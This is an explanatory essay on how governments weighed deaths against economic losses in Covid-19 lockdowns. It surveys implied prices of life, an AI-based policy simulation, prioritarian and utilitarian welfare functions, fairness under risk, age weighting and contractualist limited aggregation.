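In their model, if the UK had locked down three days later, about 32,000 more people would have died and the country would have saved about $2 billion of output, or $67,000 per extra death. The government didn't wait, so they infer that it valued a life at $67,000 or more. Locking down three days earlier would have saved about 20,000 lives at a cost of $108,000 each. The government didn't do that either, so they infer that it valued a life at less than $108,000.

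| Country | Lower bound per life | Upper bound per life |
|---|---|---|
| UK | $67,000 | $108,000 |
| US | $87,000 | $152,000 |
| Germany | $525,000 | $1.0m |
| New Zealand | $3.5m | $6.8m |
| South Korea | $6.7m | $11.6m |

Balmford and colleagues call these figures implied prices of life, and distinguish them from a VSL, which is meant to guide what governments should do. They estimate the economic losses roughly, by spreading each country's forecast loss of GDP evenly over its lockdown and attributing 15% of it to the lockdown. If the true share were 30%, every price would double, but the ranking of countries would stay the same.

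The ranking also may not reflect how highly governments valued lives. In South Korea, a three-day delay would have led to only about 182 more deaths, because so few people were infected when the government acted. Dividing the output by so few deaths gives a high price per life. The government may have valued lives highly, but it may also have spotted the danger sooner or been better prepared.

The calculation also assumes that ministers knew how many deaths a delay would cause. Balmford and colleagues reply that the benefits of lockdown were already known. Newspapers were reporting by 7 March that Wuhan's lockdown seemed to be working, and there is evidence that scientists had told the UK government about the benefits two weeks before it acted. But ministers could have known that lockdowns work without knowing that a three-day delay would lead to 32,000 more deaths. If they expected 3,200,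 the same decision implies a lower bound of $670,000 per life instead of $67,000.

Balmford and colleagues found that countries that locked down earlier tended to have shorter lockdowns. If locking down sooner would have saved both lives and money, the late lockdown was a dominated policy, like the one in the invented country, and no positive λ can justify it. The price of $108,000 would then reflect hesitation or a bad forecast rather than the value the government placed on a life.

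### Fitting a health priority to American states

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) inferred weights for all 50 US states and Washington, D.C. They used the AI Economist, a system from the software company Salesforce that finds economic policies by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error in a simulation. In the simulation, state governors choose how strict restrictions are, and the federal government chooses how much money to pay citizens.

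Each state maximises αH + (1−α)E, where H and E are its health and economic scores (higher is better for both) and α is the weight on health. The most open policy scores 0 on health and 1 on the economy, and the strictest scores the reverse. To find α, Trott and colleagues simulated the state's actual restrictions from March to December 2020 and calculated the two scores, which give one point on the state's trade-off curve. They assumed the curve has the form E = (1−H)^x, chose x so that it passes through this point, and took the α that makes this point the best on the curve.

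Suppose a state scores 0.6 on health and 0.7 on the economy. The curve passes through that point if x is about 0.39. At the best point, α/(1−α) equals the slope of the curve (ignoring its minus sign), which is x(1−H)^(x−1), or 0.68 here. That makes α about 0.41. (The printed formula maximises over α itself, which would almost always give 0 or 1, but the accompanying text describes the method used here.)

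The precise answer comes from the assumed shape of the curve. The simulations produce only three points, the two extremes and the actual result. If we join them with straight lines instead, the slope is 0.5 on one side of the actual result and 1.75 on the other. The state's policy is then the best available for any α between 0.33 and 0.64, which means the health score could have anywhere from half to nearly twice the weight of the economic score.

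Because each state's scores run between its own two extremes, the same α can also imply very different values per death in different states.

After fitting the weights, Trott and colleagues trained AI policies to maximise the same totals. The AI policies imposed stricter measures early and relaxed them sooner, with fewer deaths and higher average unemployment. They raised the federal government's total by 4.7% and also raised the totals for 33 of the 51 states. But the researchers had fitted the weights by assuming that each state's actual policy was already on its trade-off curve. If a state could do better by its own weight, that assumption was wrong, and the weight may be wrong too.

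The comparison is imperfect because the AI policies also cut federal payments from $630 billion to an average of $35 billion. Those payments count as income for the states, so some of the other 18 states may have done worse mainly because they received less money. The AI policies also had an advantage over governors in March 2020, because Trott and colleagues trained them in a simulation built on data from the whole year. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept and don't endorse using these policies in practice.

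### Why one decision reveals so little

Even with perfect data on a government's options, its choice would usually fit a wide range of weights. In the invented country with four policies, partial closures are best for any λ between $1.25 million and $5 million, so if the government chooses them, we learn only that its λ is probably in that range. We can infer even less from a decision where the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other. A government that imposes the strictest measures in the country with the hump might value preventing a death at €4.1 million or €40 million.

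Decisions also depend on forecasts. The economic loss a government will accept depends on λ times the number of deaths it expects to prevent. A government that values a death at $2 million and expects to prevent 10,000 would accept the same loss as one that values a death at $10 million and expects to prevent 2,000. Researchers who don't know what ministers expected can't tell the two apart. (The New Zealand estimate based on how South Koreans reacted to an outbreak has a similar problem, because it depends on how dangerous they thought the disease was.)

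Law and politics matter too. A governor may lack the power to close businesses, a coalition partner may threaten to resign, or an election may be near. Balmford and colleagues point out that a government that delays a lockdown also delays becoming responsible for helping the businesses it closes. When the federal government pays part of the cost, a state may choose stricter measures than it would if it had to pay for everything itself.

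A government may not have a consistent λ. The Economics Observatory contrasts ordinary policy with the rescues of the Chilean miners in 2010 and a Thai football team trapped in a cave in 2018. When people know who is in danger, they sometimes spend vast sums to save a few lives, more per life than any government could afford to spend on everyone.

Inferred weights are also of little use for judging the decisions they come from, because researchers choose the weights that make those decisions look optimal. Trott and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses such a system for real policy specify the priorities first rather than infer them afterwards.

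## Does it matter who bears the losses?

Suppose two policies each lead to 8,000 deaths and €20 billion of lost output. Under the first, most of the people who die are over 80, and well-paid professionals lose most of the income. Under the second, many of the people who die are in their forties, and cleaners and waiters lose most of the income. The sum λH + E is the same for both, whatever λ is, because it depends only on total deaths and total lost output, so a planner who thinks one policy is worse has to consider who bears the losses.

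### Why richer people's risks can count for more

Textbook cost-benefit analysis adds up what each person would pay for a policy. Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom (2021), in *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, calculated these amounts with a model of the US population. In the model, an uncontrolled epidemic kills almost 5% of people over 65 in the poorest fifth of the population and 1.6% in the richest fifth. To avoid that risk, an older person in the poorest fifth would give up about $6,200, and one in the richest fifth about $119,000. For each percentage point of risk, that is $1,250 for the poorer person and $73,000 for the richer one. The method therefore gives almost 60 times as much weight to the richer person's safety because the poorer person has much less money to spare, not because they value life less.

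Government analysts usually apply one average VSL to everyone, so that a poor person's death counts as much as a rich person's. But an average can also make poor people pay for more safety than they want. Matthew Adler, a law professor, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking Benefit-Cost Analysis for COVID-19* (2020). Someone whose VSL is $5 million would pay about $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, while an analyst who uses an average of $10 million values the same reduction at $100. If the policy costs $80 per person, it passes the analyst's test but leaves her worse off by her own judgement, unless someone else pays her share.

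Using a single value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone does not change how economic losses are weighted, so a dollar lost by a waiter still counts as much as a dollar lost by a banker.

In *What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic?* (2020), Adler tested both kinds of VSL in a simulation. With either kind, giving up as much as 80% of GDP to eliminate the virus looked better than doing nothing. Yet once the loss reached 37% of GDP, those who gained from the restrictions could no longer have compensated those who lost. When he added up wellbeing instead of money, the best policy was much less strict.

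### Adding up wellbeing instead of money

A social welfare function combines estimates of each person's lifetime wellbeing, based on income, health and length of life. A utilitarian adds up the estimates. Before adding them, a prioritarian applies a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root or a logarithm, to each one, which gives extra weight to the worse off.

In a hypothetical example, a retired engineer, aged 70, has an income of €40,000, and 24 cleaners, aged 30, have €20,000 each. Without restrictions, the engineer dies this year; with them, she lives to 80, but each cleaner loses €10,000 this year. The cleaners live to 80 either way, and apart from this loss, each person's income stays the same throughout life.

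Suppose a year on €10,000 is worth 1 point of wellbeing and each doubling of income adds another point. A year is then worth 2 points to a cleaner on €20,000 and 3 to an engineer on €40,000. If the engineer dies at 70, her lifetime wellbeing is 70 × 3, or 210 points.

| | No restrictions | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's lifetime wellbeing | 210 | 240 |
| Each cleaner's lifetime wellbeing | 160 | 159 |
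| Utilitarian total | 4,050 | 4,056 |
| Prioritarian total (sum of logarithms) | 127.15 | 127.13 |

The utilitarian favours restrictions because the engineer gains 30 points and the cleaners lose 24 in total. The prioritarian, using logarithms, opposes them because a cleaner's point gets about 1.4 times the weight of the engineer's, so the cleaners' loss outweighs her gain. A prioritarian who used a square root instead would favour restrictions, because it gives less extra weight to the worse off.

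We can see how the methods differ when richer people pay by asking how many of them could each lose €10,000 before saving the engineer was no longer worthwhile.

| Who loses €10,000 | Weighted sum at €4m per death | Utilitarian | Prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners on €20,000 | 400 | 30 | 21 |
| Lawyers on €80,000 | 400 | 156 | 222 |

The weighted sum gives the same answer in both rows. The utilitarian would ask more of the lawyers than of the cleaners, because €10,000 means less to someone with a high income. The prioritarian would ask even more of the lawyers and even less of the cleaners, because the lawyers have better lives than the engineer and the cleaners have worse ones.

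These results depend on the strength of the priority given to the worst off and on how the planner measures wellbeing, including where zero lies (here, at an income of €5,000). The priority might also change with circumstances. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) describes a welfare function that is close to utilitarian when society is badly off and gives the worst off more priority as overall welfare rises. It compares this to intensive-care units, which switch to different standards in a crisis. The paper also analyses the opposite pattern, in which the worst off get more priority as conditions worsen. The two patterns would therefore change a planner's priorities in opposite directions as an epidemic became severe.

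### How much output is it worth giving up?

Ferranna and colleagues' model has the same pattern on a national scale. They asked what is the largest share of a year's GDP that a society should be willing to lose to prevent every Covid-19 death in the year before a vaccine arrived. If it did nothing, 70% of people would catch the disease. In the cases below, poorer people are more likely to die of it and only people under 65 lose income.

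| How the lost income is shared | Cost-benefit analysis | Utilitarian | Prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer people lose a larger share of their income | 36.8% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Everyone loses the same share | 36.8% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| Richer people lose a larger share | 36.8% | 40.9% | 40.0% |

The prioritarian column uses the stronger of the two degrees of priority to the worse off that were tested, applied to how people's lives turn out. The cost-benefit column is constant because that method does not depend on who bears the losses. If restrictions cost 36.8% of GDP and the losses fell hardest on the poor, people in the poorest fifth could lose 79% of a year's income, compared with 26% for the richest fifth.

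Cost-benefit analysis does take account of who dies, but it gives more weight to the deaths of richer people, which few people would defend. When Ferranna and colleagues assumed that the risk of death didn't depend on income, more of the victims were rich, and the largest acceptable loss rose from 36.8% to 44.7% of GDP for the same number of deaths.

Here, a utilitarian should accept a loss of 15% or 41%, depending on how the government spreads the cost. Unemployment benefits paid for by richer taxpayers can therefore justify stricter restrictions, even if nobody changes their view of what a life is worth. In an earlier policy brief, Adler and colleagues found that how the cost is spread can also affect when suppression should start. In one simulation that gave strong priority to the worse off, starting early was best when richer people bore more of the cost. When poorer people bore more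 of it, starting late could be better than starting midway through the outbreak.

### A model with forty groups

A planner can use a maximum acceptable loss to decide whether to act at all, but not to choose which restrictions to impose. *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic* (Adler, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) ranked lockdown policies for the United States. It divided the population into eight age groups and five income groups, then divided those further by how long people turned out to live. Poorer people were more likely to die of Covid-19 and lost a larger share of their income.

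Each policy sets a trigger and a tightness. With the strict trigger, a lockdown begins when Covid-19 patients fill 30% of intensive-care capacity and ends when they fall to 20%. With the lax trigger, it begins at 70% and ends at 60%. Tightness is how much a lockdown cuts the number of people anyone meets, which ranges from 50% to 90%.

One study measured lifetime wellbeing as an "equivalent income", the yearly income that would make 100 healthy years just as good as the person's actual life. Someone who earns $70,000 a year and dies at 65 might consider that life as good as 100 years on $40,000. Adding up equivalent incomes gives nearly the same results as cost-benefit analysis. To give priority to the worse off, a planner chooses a degree of inequality aversion. If it is set at 2, a gain counts four times as much for someone with half the equivalent income. If it is set at 10, the gain counts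 1,024 times as much.

The ranking hardly changed. The strict trigger beat the lax one and the tightest lockdown was best, both under cost-benefit analysis with a single VSL and with inequality aversion of 2 or 10. Utilitarianism, as Ferranna and colleagues apply it, corresponds to about 1.25 on this scale because it already accounts for money mattering less to the rich, and it would presumably give the same ranking.

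Tight lockdowns did well because they brought infections down fast enough for the economy to reopen. With the strict trigger, a tight lockdown led to fewer deaths and less lost income than a moderate one. On average, every age and income group gained when a middling policy (a 70% cut in contacts and a trigger of 50%) was replaced with the most stringent one, so giving some groups priority over others can't change how the two policies rank.

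Moving from the most lenient policy to the middle one, by contrast, made younger and poorer groups worse off on average while others gained. In both moves, the rich elderly gained the most. Giving priority to the worse off still isn't an argument against protecting old people in general, since many of them spent most of their lives in poorer times and so rank low in lifetime wellbeing.

The ranking changed clearly only when the planner considered the very worst off and no one else. In this model, they are the youngest people who die at the end of the first year. Lockdowns don't save them and only lower their income for that year. For them, the strict trigger was worse than the lax one when lockdowns were moderately tight, but the tightest lockdowns were still best because they were short.

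These results depend on a government being able to cut contacts by 90%. If people will tolerate only a 70% cut, the policies that benefit everyone may not be available. The model also assumes that the planner knows how the virus behaves and that the pandemic fades after two years. For a virus three times as contagious and a third as deadly, Adler and colleagues still found tighter lockdowns better, but the strict trigger no longer had a clear advantage.

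### From the strictest lockdown to none

*Optimal Lockdown and Social Welfare* (2020) reaches much more extreme results with a simpler model. In it, everyone lives through youth, but only some people reach old age. A permanent lockdown helps more people reach old age, but it lowers output, which young workers produce and both age groups consume, and makes life less pleasant for everyone.

A utilitarian in this model wants to maximize total wellbeing, which is the number of people alive multiplied by their average wellbeing. Suppose that without a lockdown, 80 of every 100 young people reach old age, so 180 people are alive at a time (100 young and 80 old), with an average wellbeing of 10. A lockdown raises the number who reach old age to 90, so 190 people are alive, but lowers average wellbeing to 9.6. Total wellbeing rises from 1,800 to 1,824, because the number of people alive grows by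 5.6% while their average wellbeing falls by 4%.

If every further tightening lowers average wellbeing but raises the total, the strictest lockdown is best when judged by total wellbeing. The paper calls this a Covid-19 variant of the Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit drew from utilitarianism in 1984. In Parfit's case, a population with good lives is worse than a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living.

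The lockdown version seems easier to accept, since the extra years go to people who already exist and would otherwise die early. In this model, the utilitarian total is proportional to each young person's expected lifetime wellbeing, so a young person who didn't know how long she would live would choose the lockdown that maximizes the total. The strictest lockdown is best only if the final tightening still saves many lives. In the British Columbia model described earlier, deaths had almost stopped falling well before restrictions were that strict.

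The paper also considers a planner who gives absolute priority to the people who end up worst off, who are those who die before old age. In the example, 20 of every 100 people die early without a lockdown, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 10. With the lockdown, only 10 die early, but each has 9.6. Because 10 is higher than 9.6, the planner chooses no lockdown. The ten people the lockdown would have saved don't affect this choice, because the rule depends on how badly off the worst-off people are, regardless of how many there are.

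This planner also moves consumption from the old to the young until old age is barely worth living. Dying early is then no worse than living long, so preventing an early death has no value. Even if the planner can set separate lockdowns for young and old, the best level is zero for both.

The same rule would count against an ambulance service if everyone had to pay for it and some people still died young. Ordinary prioritarians don't have to accept this. Adding up the square roots of the 100 people's lifetimes in the example gives 421 without the lockdown and 425 with it. The case against lockdown also depends on restrictions always reducing the resources of people who die young. In Adler and colleagues' model, where a tight lockdown could shorten the economic damage, the tightest policy was best even for the worst off.

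### Fair chances or fair outcomes?

The prioritarian calculations so far have mostly judged policies by how people's lives turn out, which economists call the ex post approach. The ex ante approach judges them by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico 2006) calls the choice between the two the "ex ante/ex post" problem.

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi uses the example of a coin toss. In Adler and colleagues' version, Ann and Bea will each die without a vaccine, and there is only one dose. The planner can give it to Ann or toss a coin. Suppose each would have a lifetime wellbeing of 100 with the vaccine and 36 without it. Either way, one of them ends up with 100 and the other with 36, so someone who looks only at outcomes is indifferent. Many people think the toss is fairer, because it gives Bea a chance.

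The square-root curve can represent both views. If we apply it to outcomes, the total is 10 + 6 = 16, with or without the toss. If we apply it to expected wellbeing, the total is 16 when Ann simply gets the dose but about 16.5 with the toss, which gives each of them an expected 68 (√68 + √68 ≈ 16.5).

One objection to valuing chances is that the planner may never be able to stop tossing the coin. If the coin favours Ann, the next step is to give her the dose, but the planner thought a toss was better than simply giving it to her. It seems the planner should toss again. A natural reply is that Bea has now had her chance, so the situation has changed.

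Valuing chances can also mean choosing a result that is certain to be worse. Suppose Ann would reach 101 if she got the dose without a toss, perhaps because she would get it sooner. The square roots of expected wellbeing would add up to 16.05, which is less than the 16.5 with a toss, so the planner tosses the coin. Either way, one person ends up with 100 and the other with 36, when they could have had 101 and 36.

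Judging only by outcomes creates a different problem, because it can override what everyone would choose. Suppose one policy gives each person 66 for certain, and another gives each an even chance of 100 or 36. Everyone would prefer the gamble based on its expected value of 68. But an ex post prioritarian who scores each outcome by its square root picks the certain 66, which scores 8.12, over the gamble, which scores 8 (the average of 10 and 6). Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, note that no form of prioritarianism can avoid both kinds of problem. Utilitarianism can, but it gives no extra weight to the worse off.

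Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes a method that combines features of both. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages these levels across the possible outcomes. With the square-root curve, one person at 100 and another at 36 are as good as two people at 64. If Ann and Bea shared the same fate, with an even chance that both get 100 or both get 36, the average would be 68. The method therefore ranks the shared fate above the coin toss, although each woman's own chances are the same in both. It still ranks the coin toss no higher than giving Ann the dose.

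The same disagreement arises when a government chooses which of two groups to protect. Suppose ten million people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, while a thousand care-home residents each face a 10% risk. Each danger is expected to kill 100 people, and the government can remove only one. λH is the same for both. Suppose also that each person ends up with 100 points if they survive and 36 if they die. The ex post approach then also ranks the two options equally, because about 100 people end up with 36 either way.

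The ex ante approach favours the residents because their prospects are worse. But with the square-root curve, it counts their danger as only about 2% worse than the danger to the ten million. If 100 identified people faced certain death instead, it would count that as 25% worse. Someone who thinks the residents should clearly come first would have to give much more priority to people with poor prospects, or object to adding small risks together at all.

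The comparison also assumes that the ten million risks are independent. If there were instead a 1 in 100,000 chance that all ten million people would die, the expected number of deaths would still be 100. Almost certainly nobody would die, but a planner might reasonably give extra weight to the possible catastrophe.

### Is a young person's death a greater loss?

A 20-year-old who dies usually loses far more years of life than an 80-year-old does, so a utilitarian already has a reason to count the younger death as the greater loss. Counting deaths this way can change which policy is best. Adler and colleagues ran hypothetical simulations for their earlier brief. When they valued every death at 150 times GDP per person, early suppression was best. When they instead valued each lost year of life at three times GDP per person, it was better to let the virus spread for a while before suppressing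 it, because most of its victims were old.

It is less obvious whether youth should matter when the number of years at stake is the same. If one dose of a drug could give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old, defenders of the "fair innings" view would give it to the 20-year-old, who has had less life so far. A prioritarian would agree. If each year is worth one point, the square-root curve makes the ten years count about 1.7 times as much for the younger patient. In *Fair innings?*, Adler and colleagues prove that both the ex ante and the ex post versions of prioritarianism give the young this extra weight. The VSL doesn't reliably do so, and may be higher for an older person with more money to spend.

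Their simulations with US data also suggest that moderate priority for the worse off would make income irrelevant to whose life to save, while still favouring the young. A year of life adds more wellbeing for a richer person, but a poorer person has had less wellbeing so far, and the two effects roughly cancel. They point out that this fits widely held views about saving lives.

Age weighting faces several objections. An old person who dies loses all the life she has left, and many people think the state should protect everyone's remaining life equally. Counting future years can also disadvantage disabled or poor people, if they have shorter life expectancies. And age is an unreliable guide to who has had the worse life. A 75-year-old who grew up in poverty may have had less wellbeing over her whole life than a 35-year-old has already had, and economic growth will probably make the younger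 person's later years better still.

Supporters of age weighting reply that it differs from favouring one sex or race, because everyone who lives long enough is young first and old later. If the rule applied throughout people's lives, each person would get more protection when young and less when old. That is less reassuring to someone already 80 when a government adopts the rule, since she never had the extra protection. A prioritarian can more easily answer the problem of disadvantaged people with short life expectancies, because she can give extra weight to people whose lives have gone badly for any reason, including disability and poverty.

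Even a planner who counts a young person's death as the greater loss may have good reason to protect old people first. In Ferranna and colleagues' model, people over 65 are about 15 times as likely to die in an uncontrolled epidemic as younger people. When they ranked groups for scarce vaccines, poor elderly people came first even under prioritarianism, though rich elderly people could rank below poor young people.

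## May deaths be traded against economic losses at all?

Every rule described so far, except strict priority for health, allows a government to accept some deaths to avoid an economic loss. Many people think this is wrong at any exchange rate. Those who defend it usually argue that every policy short of the strictest accepts some deaths that stricter measures would prevent. They add that a government that accepts deaths to avoid a cost is trading one for the other at some rate, whether or not it admits this. They conclude that governments should state a rate and apply it consistently, because this saves more lives than hidden rates that vary between decisions.

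### Does every policy imply an exchange rate?

Governments almost certainly accept some deaths, even under the strictest policy. A lockdown can delay cancer diagnoses, and lost income shortens lives, especially in poor countries, where a recession can kill young children. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* estimates the amount of spending that causes one death at between $83.1 million and $133.8 million for 2019, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. Spending more than that to prevent a death would probably increase total deaths.

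In the invented country with four policies, prompt lockdown prevents 5,000 more deaths than partial closures and costs $25 billion more. At the midpoint, losing $25 billion would cause about 230 deaths, so someone who cared only about the number of deaths would still choose lockdown. If the extra cost were $600 billion, they would have to reject it. Even people who refuse to weigh money against lives therefore have a maximum λ, though it is nearly eight times the $14.1 million that the US health department uses.

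A single choice to accept deaths usually implies only a range of rates. For example, a government that chooses partial closures has a λ between $1.25 million and $5 million. Further choices can narrow the range. If the same government turns down a road-safety programme that would prevent deaths at $3 million each, its λ is at most $3 million. But if it turns down a programme that would prevent them at $1 million each, no single rate fits both that decision and the partial closures.

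That government may have had a reason to treat the two cases differently, though an economist might call it inconsistent. Most drivers accept a risk for their own benefit, while a shopper with the virus can infect a stranger who never agreed to the risk. We can infer a rate only if the government cared about nothing but deaths and money. Even then, some choices fit no rate at all, such as r = 0.5 in the country with the hump-shaped total.

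The inference also depends on what ministers knew, so *Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* (2020) tries to value the UK lockdown by the benefits that the government's decision implied when it was made. Balmford and colleagues, by contrast, find that their lowest prices of life fall further once they correct for deaths that official counts missed. Even a perfectly inferred rate would show only what trade-off a government made, not whether that trade-off was permissible.

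One argument for consistency is that it saves more lives for the same money. Suppose a transport ministry pays up to $9 million to prevent a death and a health ministry pays up to $1 million. Moving $9 million from the least cost-effective transport project to health would result in one more transport death but prevent about nine other deaths. Real differences can be larger. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, compared 587 ways of saving lives. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At those medians, the money needed to save one year of life through toxin control would save almost 150 through medicine.

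In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, Heinzerling objects that Tengs's later work with John Graham rests on controversial moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. She also accuses Graham of misreading the data when he says that federal regulation amounts to the "statistical murder" of 60,000 Americans a year. In practice, if the government scraps a rule on toxic waste, the savings also go to the factory rather than to a hospital.

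Consistency doesn't guarantee fewer deaths either. If both ministries adopted the $1 million limit, each dollar spent would save more lives on average, but the transport ministry would cancel projects and more people would die. The argument shows that governments can't avoid trade-offs, and that using very different rates for similar risks loses lives that the same money could have saved, but not that governments should make these trade-offs by adding up everyone's losses.

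### Missed coffees and the World Cup

John and Curran (2022), in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*, describe an imaginary meeting at which the UK government is about to approve a lockdown because its benefits slightly exceed its costs. A representative of the coffee shop chain Costa arrives with good survey evidence that very many people are slightly annoyed about missing their daily coffee. If the government counts this annoyance, the costs exceed the benefits.

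Ordinary cases can give this result too. If people would pay €2 to avoid missing a coffee, and λ is €4 million, then two million missed coffees count as much as one death. If 50 million people each miss one coffee a day for 60 days, the total loss is €6 billion, which counts as much as 1,500 deaths.

One could reply that no real analyst would include such a thing. John and Curran answer that measures of economic output already combine very different losses. In E(r), €2 less spent on coffee counts the same as €2 less for a waiter's rent.

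The coffee case is modelled on an example by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, which Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to stop broadcasting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour to go, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. With enough viewers, their total frustration would exceed his pain, but Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubted that most people would agree.

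People who favour adding up losses can point out that we already accept some deaths for many small pleasures. Some fans die on the road on the way to a match, and nobody thinks that is a reason to cancel it. But each of those fans took a tiny risk for their own enjoyment, whereas Jones would certainly suffer for the enjoyment of others.

### Comparing complaints instead of totals

In *The Ethics of Lockdown*, John (2020) explains why this difference might matter. In his example, you wake up in hospital to learn that a doctor has removed one of your kidneys without your consent. If this was the only way to save your life, you have gained more than you lost. If it saved a stranger's life instead, the total gain is the same, but the operation needs a different kind of justification. Philosophers call the idea behind this distinction the separateness of persons. For John's parents, lockdown was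 like the first operation, because the virus could have made them very ill. For his children, who had little to fear from the virus, it was more like the second. He criticises the UK government for presenting lockdown in spring 2020 as if it were in everyone's own interest.

Scanlon's contractualism requires a policy to be justifiable to each person it affects. John and Curran use it to replace cost-benefit analysis. For each policy, they ask what complaint a typical member of each group would have against it, and they choose the policy against which the strongest complaint is weakest. They don't add complaints together, so a million coffee drinkers have no stronger a complaint against lockdown than one does.

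John and Curran start from a strict lockdown for everyone, because anyone might be carrying the virus and people may defend themselves against the risk that others pose. They contrast this with a law forcing women aged 50 to 70 to attend breast-cancer screening. They think such a law would be wrong even if its total benefits exceeded its costs, because a woman who skips screening endangers nobody else. A sum of health and economic losses doesn't reflect whether the people being restricted endanger others.

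Groups can then "contract out" of the lockdown. Schoolchildren, for example, could propose reopening schools. They have a serious complaint against staying at home, because they are losing their education and the disease poses little danger to them. If nobody has a stronger complaint against reopening, schools should open. The result can vary by place. Students in Manchester and Cambridge dislike lockdown equally, but their neighbours have a weaker complaint against letting them out where the virus is rare.

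Kugelberg (2021), in *Values for victims and vectors of disease*, supports this approach but thinks it omits an important part of Scanlon's theory, the value people place on having a choice. She expects the strongest contractualist objections to lockdown to be based on that value.

### Small risks to many people

Suppose that lifting restrictions in a country of 50 million people would cause 1,000 deaths and save each person €500. At a λ of €4 million per death, the deaths count for €4 billion and the savings for €25 billion, so the weighted sum favours lifting the restrictions.

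John and Curran judge complaints ex ante, by each person's risk. If the risk is the same for everyone, each person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying. At €4 million per death, that risk counts for €80, much less than the €500 loss, so each person has more reason to want the restrictions lifted than kept. When risks and losses are the same for everyone and λ reflects what people would pay for their own safety, contractualism and the weighted sum agree, because the sum is one person's calculation multiplied by 50 million.

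Now suppose that all 1,000 deaths would be among 10,000 care-home residents, who each have a 10% risk of dying. The weighted sum is the same as before and still favours lifting the restrictions. But a resident's complaint about a 10% risk of death is much stronger than anyone's complaint about losing €500, so John and Curran's method would keep the restrictions.

This result depends on how the planner groups people. If she puts the whole country in one group, the average risk is still 1 in 50,000, and lifting the restrictions seems to be in everyone's interest. But each of us belongs to many groups with different risks, and a person may have no single true risk. John discusses this problem and defends grouping people by age in the case of Covid-19, because the evidence that risk varies with age is strong, people's ages are easy to find out, and age is part of how they see themselves.

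Other contractualists judge complaints ex post, by the harm people end up suffering. Someone will die whether the risk is spread out or concentrated, and that person's complaint is stronger than a complaint about €500, so these contractualists would keep the restrictions in both cases. The same reasoning seems to rule out driving. John and Curran can allow driving, because the small risk of a fatal accident may be worth it for each person.

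### Counting only serious losses

If only the strongest individual complaint matters, saving five people is no better than saving one. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now thinks it was a mistake to rule out adding up different people's complaints altogether. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person on a rock or two on another. The one person's reason to be saved balances that of one of the two, but the other's reason still counts in favor of saving the pair. The one person therefore can't reasonably reject a principle that requires the rescuer to save the two.

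It is harder to say whether lesser harms can outweigh a death. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) examines limited aggregation, the view that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death but no number of mild headaches could. In a common version, described in a summary of Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, a complaint counts only if it is strong enough compared with the competing ones, and the planner adds up the complaints that count.

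John and Curran apply limited aggregation to delayed cancer diagnoses. In their example, a million older people each have a complaint of strength 0.4 against lifting lockdown, and 500,000 potential cancer patients each have a complaint of strength 0.7 against keeping it. The complaints total 400,000 against lifting lockdown and 350,000 against keeping it, so John and Curran would keep it, even though each potential cancer patient has a stronger complaint than any older person.

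Limited aggregation replaces E(r) in the weighted sum with a smaller figure that includes only serious losses. Suppose a restriction would prevent 2,000 deaths, worth €8 billion at a λ of €4 million. It would cost 40 million people €150 each and another 200,000 people €20,000 each. The total economic loss is €10 billion, so the restriction fails under the ordinary sum. If the planner ignores losses below €10,000 per person, only €4 billion remains, and the restriction passes.

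The same €10 billion would now count for nothing if the government spread it evenly, for example by compensating the 200,000 people out of general taxes. This makes some sense, because nobody suffers badly when a loss is shared. But if the government adopts 100 policies that each cost everyone €150, each person loses €15,000, and none of that loss is counted when each policy is assessed separately. Scanlon makes a similar point about pollution, where many trivial effects on one person can add up to a serious burden. A planner therefore has to consider what people lose from all such policies together.

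A more technical problem arises when the losses on one side determine which losses count on the other. Suppose a death has strength 100, a severe impairment 11 and a mild one 1.5, and a loss counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest loss on the other side. A planner can save one person from death or ten from severe impairment. She saves the ten, because their losses total 110 against 100. Then she learns that each option would also save ten other people from mild impairment. Those mild impairments count in the first option, where the threshold is 1.1, but not in the second, where it is 10. The totals are now 115 for the first option and 110 for the second, so she saves the one from death instead, even though both options have improved by the same amount.

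With these strengths, saving 100 people from mild impairment also beats saving ten from severe impairment (150 against 110), and saving the ten beats saving one from death. But saving the one from death beats saving the 100, because their complaints don't count against a death. Limited aggregation can therefore rank policies in a circle, which is impossible if each policy is ranked by a single total.

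A fixed cut-off avoids these problems, because the same losses count whatever they are weighed against. But a cut-off at €10,000 means that one person's loss of €10,001 outweighs a million losses of €9,999. Some defenders of a fixed cut-off draw the line at what people need for a decent life, such as health, food and the ability to form relationships, rather than at a sum of money. This gives a reason for where the line falls, though borderline cases remain.

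The philosopher Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation faces a dilemma. On some versions, one group's claims can outweigh another's in each of two cases but lose when the cases are combined. A planner might then favour lockdown in each of two regions considered separately, but oppose it when she considers them together. This can't happen with a weighted sum if the losses in the two regions are independent. Other versions avoid this result, but adding claims to both groups can then make the losing group win, even if the winning group gained more and stronger claims. Hart (2025) defends limited aggregation against Horton's argument in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*.

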